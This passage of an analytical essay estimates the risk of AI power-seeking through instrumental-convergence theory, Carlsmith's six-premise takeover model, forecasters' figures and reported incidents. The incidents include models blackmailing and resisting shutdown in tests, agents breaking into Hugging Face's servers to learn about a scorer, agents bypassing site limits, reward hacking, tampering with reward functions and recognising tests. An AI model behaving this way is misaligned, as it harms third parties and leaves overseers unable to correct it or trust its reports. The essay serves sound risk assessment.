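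Gallow also points out that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, it has eleven possible plans, depending on when, if ever, it takes the safe option. Ten of them begin with pulling the trigger, so if all else is equal, an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

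The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and extends the range in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility will prefer the first position, whatever its goals, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. Survival often meets this condition, or nearly does, because a surviving agent can always do nothing and so get much the same result as if it had been destroyed. Russian roulette doesn't meet it, because an agent that pulls the trigger gives up the certainty of surviving. Gallow and Tarsney can therefore both be right.

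Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to a half and leaves the rest at a sixth each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers the second, where its chance of success is a half rather than a third. Predicting which position an agent would probably choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

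Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour much better for a system with a good chance of near-absolute power than for one among many. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is worth a great deal to almost any agent, but for one system among many, a grab for power is risky and closes off other good options. A system that already expects a good outcome without seizing power may be an exception, depending on its goals.

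### How much power, and at what cost to others

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than its defenders establish. Even if power helps with many goals, the argument must also show that agents would pursue it, and would do so far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily wiping out every competitor.

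This objection affects the probability of catastrophe more than it affects B. An AI that secretly copies itself to another company's servers has acted on an unintended reason to seek power, even if it would never harm anyone to get more power. Someone who accepts Thorstad's point might therefore leave B fairly high and lower the later probabilities.

Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count states. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the toy case, turning shutdown into 97 separate dream states would make 97% of reward functions favour it over the three rooms. Developers could then make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, which nobody believes. A more plausible response is that a sophisticated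 agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, but that would mean the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent wants.

The objection succeeds against the three-quarters figure, because that figure depends on how finely the modeller divides up the states. It is much weaker against Tarsney's argument about survival, which compares what an agent could bring about in each position without counting states. But that argument assumes that the agent gives up almost nothing by staying on and has no aversion to resisting shutdown.

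Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about which goals it could easily have had. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes would create many more rearrangements that favour crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a capable AI with reasonably good training might reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering people.

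Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial reply, because the training data can't exclude their rearrangements. But Thorstad rejects their assumption of a random pick, and nothing in their proof supports it. The disagreement is about how well training teaches values that hold up in new situations.

Thorstad is optimistic about language models here. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because it must cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself in that position, then asked whether it would consider doing the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Earlier examples of badly misplaced goals often came from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them.

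The answer is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the request as a decent person would. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can understand a value without having it, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system that aimed to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it. Moral understanding does remove one route to disaster, in which a system takes a careless instruction literally because it can't tell what the person meant. But training could still produce a system that understands people's wishes and doesn't share them.

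### Using the theory in an estimate

The theory gives good reason to take B seriously. A capable planner with long-term goals, freedom to act and a realistic chance of gaining great power would have reasons to seek that power unless something in its goals prevented it. Developers therefore can't count on a harmless-sounding objective to produce harmless behaviour. None of the papers derives a probability of B from this argument, and the three-quarters figure in the toy case is not an estimate of that probability.

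The theorem leaves out the effect of training on a system's goals. Suppose training has some chance of giving a system goals that make it accept shutdown, and that otherwise its goals are as random as in the toy case. If the chance of good goals is 90%, the system avoids shutdown with a probability of 7.5%, which is three-quarters of the remaining 10%. If the chance of good goals is 20%, that probability rises to 60%. The three-quarters from the theorem is the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about training.

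The number of systems matters too, because B requires only that *some* of them have such goals. If each of 20 systems had an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one having such goals would be 64%. If developers all used the same methods, so that either every system had such goals or none did, the probability would stay at 5%. Real systems probably fall between these cases, since companies copy one another's techniques but train on different data and towards different objectives.

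An estimate of B therefore depends on which goals training produces, how reliably those goals carry over to situations the training didn't cover, and how similar the failures are across developers. Researchers can show mathematically why each factor matters, but they can estimate its value only by studying trained systems.

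## What the behaviour of current AI systems adds

Since 2025, language models have threatened fictional executives, resisted being switched off and broken into another company's servers. None came close to taking power from anyone. Their behaviour is still relevant to B, because developers may train later and more capable systems in similar ways. How much it should change an estimate depends on what else could explain it.

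### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule shows how much a new observation should change a probability. In its odds form, the rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone gives B a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. An observation twice as likely if B is true as if B is false changes the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%, and one four times as likely changes them to 4 to 9, or 31%.

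An alarming observation can have a ratio close to 1. If a clever enough tester could get a model to threaten someone whether or not B is true, the threat is hardly evidence for B.

The absence of serious incidents is also evidence about whether advanced AI will develop dangerous instrumental goals. Suppose the chance of a serious incident by now was 80% if it will and 40% if it won't. An incident would raise a 10% estimate to about 18%, and the absence of one would lower it to just under 4%. It would therefore be inconsistent to raise the estimate after an incident but leave it unchanged if none occurred.

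Three independent observations, each twice as likely if advanced AI will develop dangerous instrumental goals than if it won't, would raise an estimate of 10% to 47%. But incidents involving similar models are not independent. If the same training fault caused all three, the second and third add little evidence once the first is known.

The same act can also have different causes. A model might resist shutdown because staying on helps it reach a goal, because training has made it too eager to finish whatever it starts, or because it is imitating stories about AI. The first two overlap, since a model that stays on to finish its work is treating continued operation as an instrumental goal, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. B depends on how long such a goal lasts and how much having power would help achieve it.

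### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models had harmless business goals, could read sensitive information and could send emails on their own. The researchers then either threatened a model with replacement or changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. In one run, a model read emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair, according to The Jerusalem Post.

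This looks like a clear example of an instrumental goal, since the blackmail served to keep the model running. But the researchers had removed the harmless options, so the results don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary work.

There is also good evidence of imitation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's Claude models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as they expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model that was only working out how to reach its goal should have behaved much the same under any name. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also made misconduct less common, even though the stories weren't specifically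 about blackmail.

The case for B is weaker if the models were imitating scheming AIs, but it still holds some weight, because a model playing that role can do damage if it has a real email account. The Jerusalem Post also reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real, which is some evidence against the view that they were only continuing a story.

Palisade Research ran a simpler test the same year. It gave models a task and warned them that a message might announce the shutdown of their machine before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to (Schlatter, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*).

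Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did, as BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* recounts. A model told both to finish a task and to accept shutdown has to work out which instruction takes priority. Palisade tried telling models that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the behaviour but probably not all of it.

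Self-preservation for its own sake doesn't fit well either. Schlatter found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. There is no obvious reason why a wish to survive would depend on where the instruction appears.

A reader's comment under *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* offers a more convincing explanation of the resistance. Developers train reasoning models on tasks that a program grades automatically, and the models may go on acting as if a hidden grader will score them at the end. If this is right, a model should stop resisting when told that the grader rewards accepting shutdown. It would also mean that the model has a reason to stay on only until it finishes the task.

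### Incidents outside the script

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to break into software by using a specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

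The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, used AI to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
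| helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended, because an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. They wanted to make cheating look legitimate, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually make the check they were worried about.

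The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of instrumental goals among current systems. The agents' assignment didn't involve Hugging Face's servers or credentials, which they sought only as a means to something else. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, so misunderstanding doesn't explain it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined anyway. The investigators found between three and six examples of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did. The agents' behaviour fits an earlier finding in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models cheated even though they knew it went against users' intentions.

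The agents did much less to ensure their own survival. Some risked or gave up their runs so that others could learn about the scorer. That counts against a general drive for self-preservation, but it fits Bostrom's exception for software that exists in many copies, since about 95% of the agents were instances of the same internal model. One OpenAI researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behaviour.

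The motive figures are rough. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's terms also excluded the questions that matter most for B, which are how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

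Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what to conclude from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One blamed the benchmark, arguing that impossible tasks are well known to provoke cheating and that a hacking test makes hacking the obvious response. Another saw the behaviour people had long predicted, in which resourceful agents work backwards from an uninteresting goal with no concern for what the people who set it wanted. These views are compatible. The impossible tasks probably triggered the attack, but ordinary work also includes tasks that can't be done as specified, and a safe agent would report the problem and stop.

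According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the Claude incidents it disclosed in October 2026 as persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as given works around a restriction. One model met an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to complete its calculations. In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the required fee. Gaining access was an instrumental goal in these cases, though a very limited one.

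Other cases in the same disclosure had little to do with power. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted one form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions didn't explicitly bar it from submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. If so, the tip was closer to imitation than to a plan. But *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives. This caution also applies to the motives in the table above.

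An earlier incident is even weaker evidence. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its hacking exercise impossible and tried eight times to quit. Unable to leave, it attacked a real organisation's machine, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. The model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the target might be an unrelated third party. This was reckless, but an agent intent on gaining access would probably not have tried to quit first.

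In a list of criticisms reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin says Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were the result of misconfigured tests "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Both explanations can be true of the same incident. A misconfigured test can give a model internet access, but what the model does with that access depends partly on its training.

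### Training as cause and remedy

An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence about where the behaviour comes from. Anthropic reviewed the environments it used for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, and found problems in more than 10% of them. These included broken tasks, faulty settings and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed or had produced reward hacking.

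According to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a model tried in simulations, after training, to escape its test environment, attack internal and outside systems, and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved comparably.

The comparison makes this better evidence for B than another incident would be. Nobody gave the model a goal of gaining access or control, yet training on flawed tasks was enough to make it seek both. This gives developers something specific to fix. However, the experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, so it doesn't show how often normal training would have the same effect.

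Kutasov and colleagues used training to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which initially misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the AI's choices, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

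They then tried a less direct method, training the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas instead of training it on dilemmas it faced itself. This worked as well as the larger set of examples but used one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, so the training had probably changed more than its response to one kind of test.

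Training directly on close copies of the tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

Sonnet 4.5 was also good at detecting tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says it seemed 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations partly because it detected that it was being tested. Good scores are therefore modest evidence of alignment too, since a well-aligned model would earn them but so might a badly aligned one that recognises the test.

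### How far to move B and C

The attack on Hugging Face and the experiment with faulty environments deserve the most weight as evidence for B. Together with the weaker cases, they might justify a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4, which would raise an estimate of 10% to between 18% and 31%, and an estimate of 50% to between 67% and 80%. A much higher ratio would be hard to defend, because the incidents have overlapping causes and developers have decades to change their methods before the 2060s.

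The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This suggests that similar training methods produce similar faults. If so, each new incident is less informative, but it is also less likely that only one careless company has the problem.

Several major surveys closed before July 2026, so their respondents could not take the attack on Hugging Face into account. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran in 2022, the latest ESPAI results described above are from 2023, and LEAP asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The attack doesn't necessarily justify raising every estimate, because someone who already expected such incidents by 2026 has less reason to update than someone who thought them far-fetched.

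The evidence should change estimates of C less than estimates of B, because C also requires effects on the scale of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. The Hugging Face agents were willing to act, but many of their runs ended abruptly on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents also rarely seemed to consider whether people would detect them. A more capable system probably would, and might then hold back or hide its actions. The high participation rate in July is therefore a poor guide to how often such a system would act.

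## Multiplying the steps: Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

The theory of instrumental goals and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 each bear on only one or two steps in the argument for catastrophe. Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires a probability for every step. Carlsmith assigned these in 2021 for an argument with six premises, covering the period up to 2070. Each credence in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, so the last column gives the probability that every premise up to and including that row is true.

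| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Damage: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
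| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these views "rough, unstable" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the post that announced the work. He also said they were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time.

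### What counts as an APS system

An APS system has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. This bar is lower than the one for HLMI, since a system that outperformed every human hacker and strategist could meet it without being able to do most other jobs. Carlsmith deliberately set it low enough to include some systems that might not threaten anyone.

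It also plans as an agent, meaning it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that serve its objectives. MuZero, a program that learns how a game works and then plans its moves, meets this condition. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that only writes a good business plan on request, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions.

Finally, the system has strategic awareness, which means it can predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. It could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. The Go program AlphaGo plans very well but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board.

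### Feasibility and incentives

The 65% for feasibility is mainly Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy, and he invited readers to substitute their own figure. The forecasts available in 2026 support a figure above 90%.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the next premise. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, developers could have an incentive to build APS systems without caring whether their products plan. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the usefulness of such systems. Running a company or a research programme requires choosing actions by their likely results, and a system that can't do this can't take over much of the work. Training planners may also be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, or planning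 may emerge in a system trained to do something else.

His 20% doubt comes mostly from the possibility that such tasks don't need planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith thinks people have a quite poor record when they claim that an AI would need some human ability to do a given task. Specialised programs might do the work instead. One could propose plans for a company, a second could predict the earnings from each plan, and a third could predict whether human judges would consider each plan legal and ethical. However, the programs together would still form a system that plans strategically. Dividing the work does let people perform some of the steps, but they would slow the system down, and competitors would be tempted to remove them.

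AI companies have since put great effort into building agents, including the ones OpenAI was testing in July 2026. This has removed most of the doubt about incentives, so 80% now looks low.

### Alignment

The alignment premise depends on how well a system must behave to count as aligned. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if its objectives wouldn't lead it to misbehave in any physically possible situation, and practically aligned if they don't lead it to misbehave in the situations it actually encounters. For example, a system that would seize power only if someone gave it control of an army is practically aligned as long as nobody gives it one. For this premise, Carlsmith applies the practical standard to power-seeking alone, so developers can succeed either by improving the system's objectives or by restricting the situations it encounters.

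Improving the objectives is hard partly because of reward hacking. In one case Carlsmith cites, an AI trained with human feedback to grasp an object learned instead to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping the object.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its measure of success is sound, as the agent in CoinRun did. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which agents evolved in a simulated world where trees sheltered them from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave.

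Developers could reduce the danger by making each system good at only one thing, or by giving systems short-term goals, since most attempts to gain power take time to produce benefits. But companies and governments have long-term goals and will want help with them.

Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, but he gives the premise only 40% because practical alignment may be much easier, and because a dangerous system must also look attractive enough to deploy. Companies would face lawsuits, regulation and public anger if they released a system they couldn't trust. A system could hide its aims, but only if it cared about the long term, had something to gain from release and escaped detection. Unless systems successfully deceive their testers, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems in time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is good at recognising tests, which is a reason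 to rely on such testing a little less.

However, a company may overestimate its control over a system because the system is very profitable, and other companies may knowingly take the risk because they face competition.

### From damage to catastrophe

Carlsmith puts the probability of damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, in 2021 prices, at 65%. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than that of the Chernobyl disaster, but far less than the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion. The 65% is conditional on the earlier premises that APS systems are valuable and that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones. Some developers are also more careful than others, and Carlsmith, with climate change in mind, is pessimistic about international cooperation. The other 35% reflects the chance that smaller failures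 will come first and provoke an adequate response, that the systems will be too limited to do so much harm, or that companies and governments will avoid such an expensive mistake.

Carlsmith gives the disempowerment premise 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the loss of all human power, especially if AI improves gradually and people have time to react. But by this stage people have already failed to respond to several warnings, so Carlsmith doesn't assume they would respond better to the next one.

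Carlsmith gives the last premise 95% and admits to having thought little about it. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI systems might one day be the right choice, but wants humanity to make that choice with understanding instead of losing control by accident. The premise doesn't assume that people have a right to rule over AI forever.

### What the product means

The six credences multiply to 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1%. The product of the first four, through the damage premise, is 13.5%. This figure is more relevant to dangerous instrumental goals because it is the chance that misaligned systems seek power with large effects (event C in the chain described earlier), whether or not people then regain control.

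If Carlsmith's numbers are right, event B also has a probability of at least 13.5%, because a system can't act on a reason to seek power unless it has one. The probability is probably higher, since B can happen without C. The 20.8% one row earlier is not an estimate of B, because the alignment premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. Some systems could have dangerous goals even if safe ones were just as easy to build.

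The total is also a minimum because it leaves out cases such as someone deploying an APS system by accident or out of scientific curiosity, or a weaker system seeking power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these. He also tried a version with only three premises, assigning 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to catastrophe if both are true. The result is 4.6%, but this is hardly independent support because he was trying to keep his probabilities consistent.

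Carlsmith's own uncertainty is much greater than these differences. With low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. He also had more general doubts, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong and he had discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

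In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Modest increases in two premises are enough to double the original total. Raising alignment from 40% to 60% and disempowerment from 40% to 55% would bring it to 10.6%. Even with those two left at 40%, AI progress since 2021 would bring the total much of the way there. With feasibility and incentives both at 95%, the total is 8.9%, and the product of the premises up to and including damage rises from 13.5% to 23.5%.

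By late 2023, Carlsmith had become somewhat more sceptical of his assessment after seeing lower estimates from superforecasters, but he gave no new overall probability. He later left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and 12 agreed to publish them. Four are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland now work on forecasts at the AI Futures Project. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

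The "first four" column multiplies each person's answers up to the damage premise, and a dash means that the reviewer gave no separate answer.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | First four | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.005% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | – | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
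| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 1.8% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 5.2% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 2.3% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 3.6% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 8.8% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 14% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 25% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
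| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 39% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 47% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | – | over 77% |

The median total is just under 3% and the mean is about 17%. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so neither figure is a survey result.

Lifland's total is about 74 times Ben Garfinkel's because moderate differences on individual premises multiply. The largest gap is on alignment, where Lifland's figure is five times as high, because Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Lifland's figure is also 2.7 times as high for disempowerment, 2.2 times for feasibility and 1.8 times for damage, with small differences on the other two premises.

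Thorstad's total is so low because of his answers for alignment (0.1%) and disempowerment (0.5%). Replacing them with Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise the total from 0.00002% to 0.7%. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

Soares and Leopold Aschenbrenner disagreed about whether people could recover from a large failure. Aschenbrenner thought recovery would be fairly easy as long as AI didn't improve very suddenly, because rival systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power would help. Soares replied in effect that this would require a system within a narrow range of ability, strong enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to stop. He therefore gave a single 95% to catastrophe once dangerous systems are deployed, and multiplied it by 85% for feasibility and 95% for a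 premise like alignment.

Wallace and the software engineer both ended up at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but thought large failures very likely if someone did. The software engineer expected people to build the systems and prevent large failures, partly because far fewer organisations can build such AI than can emit carbon dioxide, which makes cooperation easier than Carlsmith's comparison with climate change suggests. If both now raised feasibility to 95% and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would be about 16% and the engineer's would still be 2%. Wallace might also change other estimates, however, having suspected that people would have to understand AI's goals before they could build such systems.

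Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He, Soares and Lifland all suspected that the multi-step format lowers estimates. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022), Lifland wrote that he would prefer to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. According to the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah entered his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then about 4% after reconsidering the damage premise.

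### The superforecasters' answers

Under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. It counted 10 of them as AI experts. They first answered individually in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians with Carlsmith's own figures.

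| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| *Product of the first four* | *13.5%* | *8.6%* | *10.4%* |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of all six* | *5.1%* | *0.9%* | *0.2%* |
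| Direct overall estimate | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

On the question closest to dangerous instrumental goals, the superforecasters nearly agreed with Carlsmith. Their final medians imply a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned power-seeking, compared with his 13.5%. They thought dangerous systems more likely and large damage less likely, and these differences almost cancelled out. They disagreed mainly about the last two premises, which together give the probability that a trillion-dollar failure becomes an existential catastrophe. That probability is 38% on Carlsmith's figures and 2% on theirs. Comparing only the overall estimates, 5% against 1% or 0.2%, could wrongly suggest that superforecasters dismiss the idea of AI seeking power.

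The median direct estimate of 1% is five times the product of the medians. When the superforecasters worked alone, their direct median was lower than the product, at 0.3% compared with 0.9%. Both mismatches could arise even if every forecaster was consistent, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. Suppose three people rate two premises. One answers 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the last 50% and 50%. The medians are 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, but the median of the three people's products is 9%. If the last person answers 10% and 10% instead, the product of the medians falls to 1%, while the median product is still 9%.

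A few people's overall estimates don't match the product of their six answers. One AI expert gave 15% overall, but that person's answers multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, with answers that multiply to less than 0.01%. Both gave the same figure overall as for disempowerment, so they may have taken the last question to be conditional on some of the earlier premises. The superforecasters disagreed with one another as widely as the invited reviewers did. Working alone, they gave the damage premise probabilities from 0.001% to 100%.

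They gave higher estimates on some extra questions. They put the chance at 6% that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Since they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, the overall risk is about 2.4%, over a period that runs 130 years longer. The 40% is half their figure for APS systems. AGI and APS systems are defined differently, so both figures can be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap.

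Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, their accuracy on questions about the distant future is largely unproven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. He also considered the last premise, where the median fell from 76.5% to 40%, largely a matter of ethics, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight. That is a fair point about the last premise, but it doesn't apply to disempowerment, a factual question on which the two sides differ by a factor of eight. He acknowledged that lower numbers should make him less worried if higher ones would have made him more worried.

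Lifland (2022), in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, reports that members of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, discussed the same report section by section over a few weekly meetings and reached much higher estimates. Almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, compared with the 0.5% that follows from the superforecasters' medians. Eleven members later estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5% and averaged 25% after the highest and lowest were dropped.

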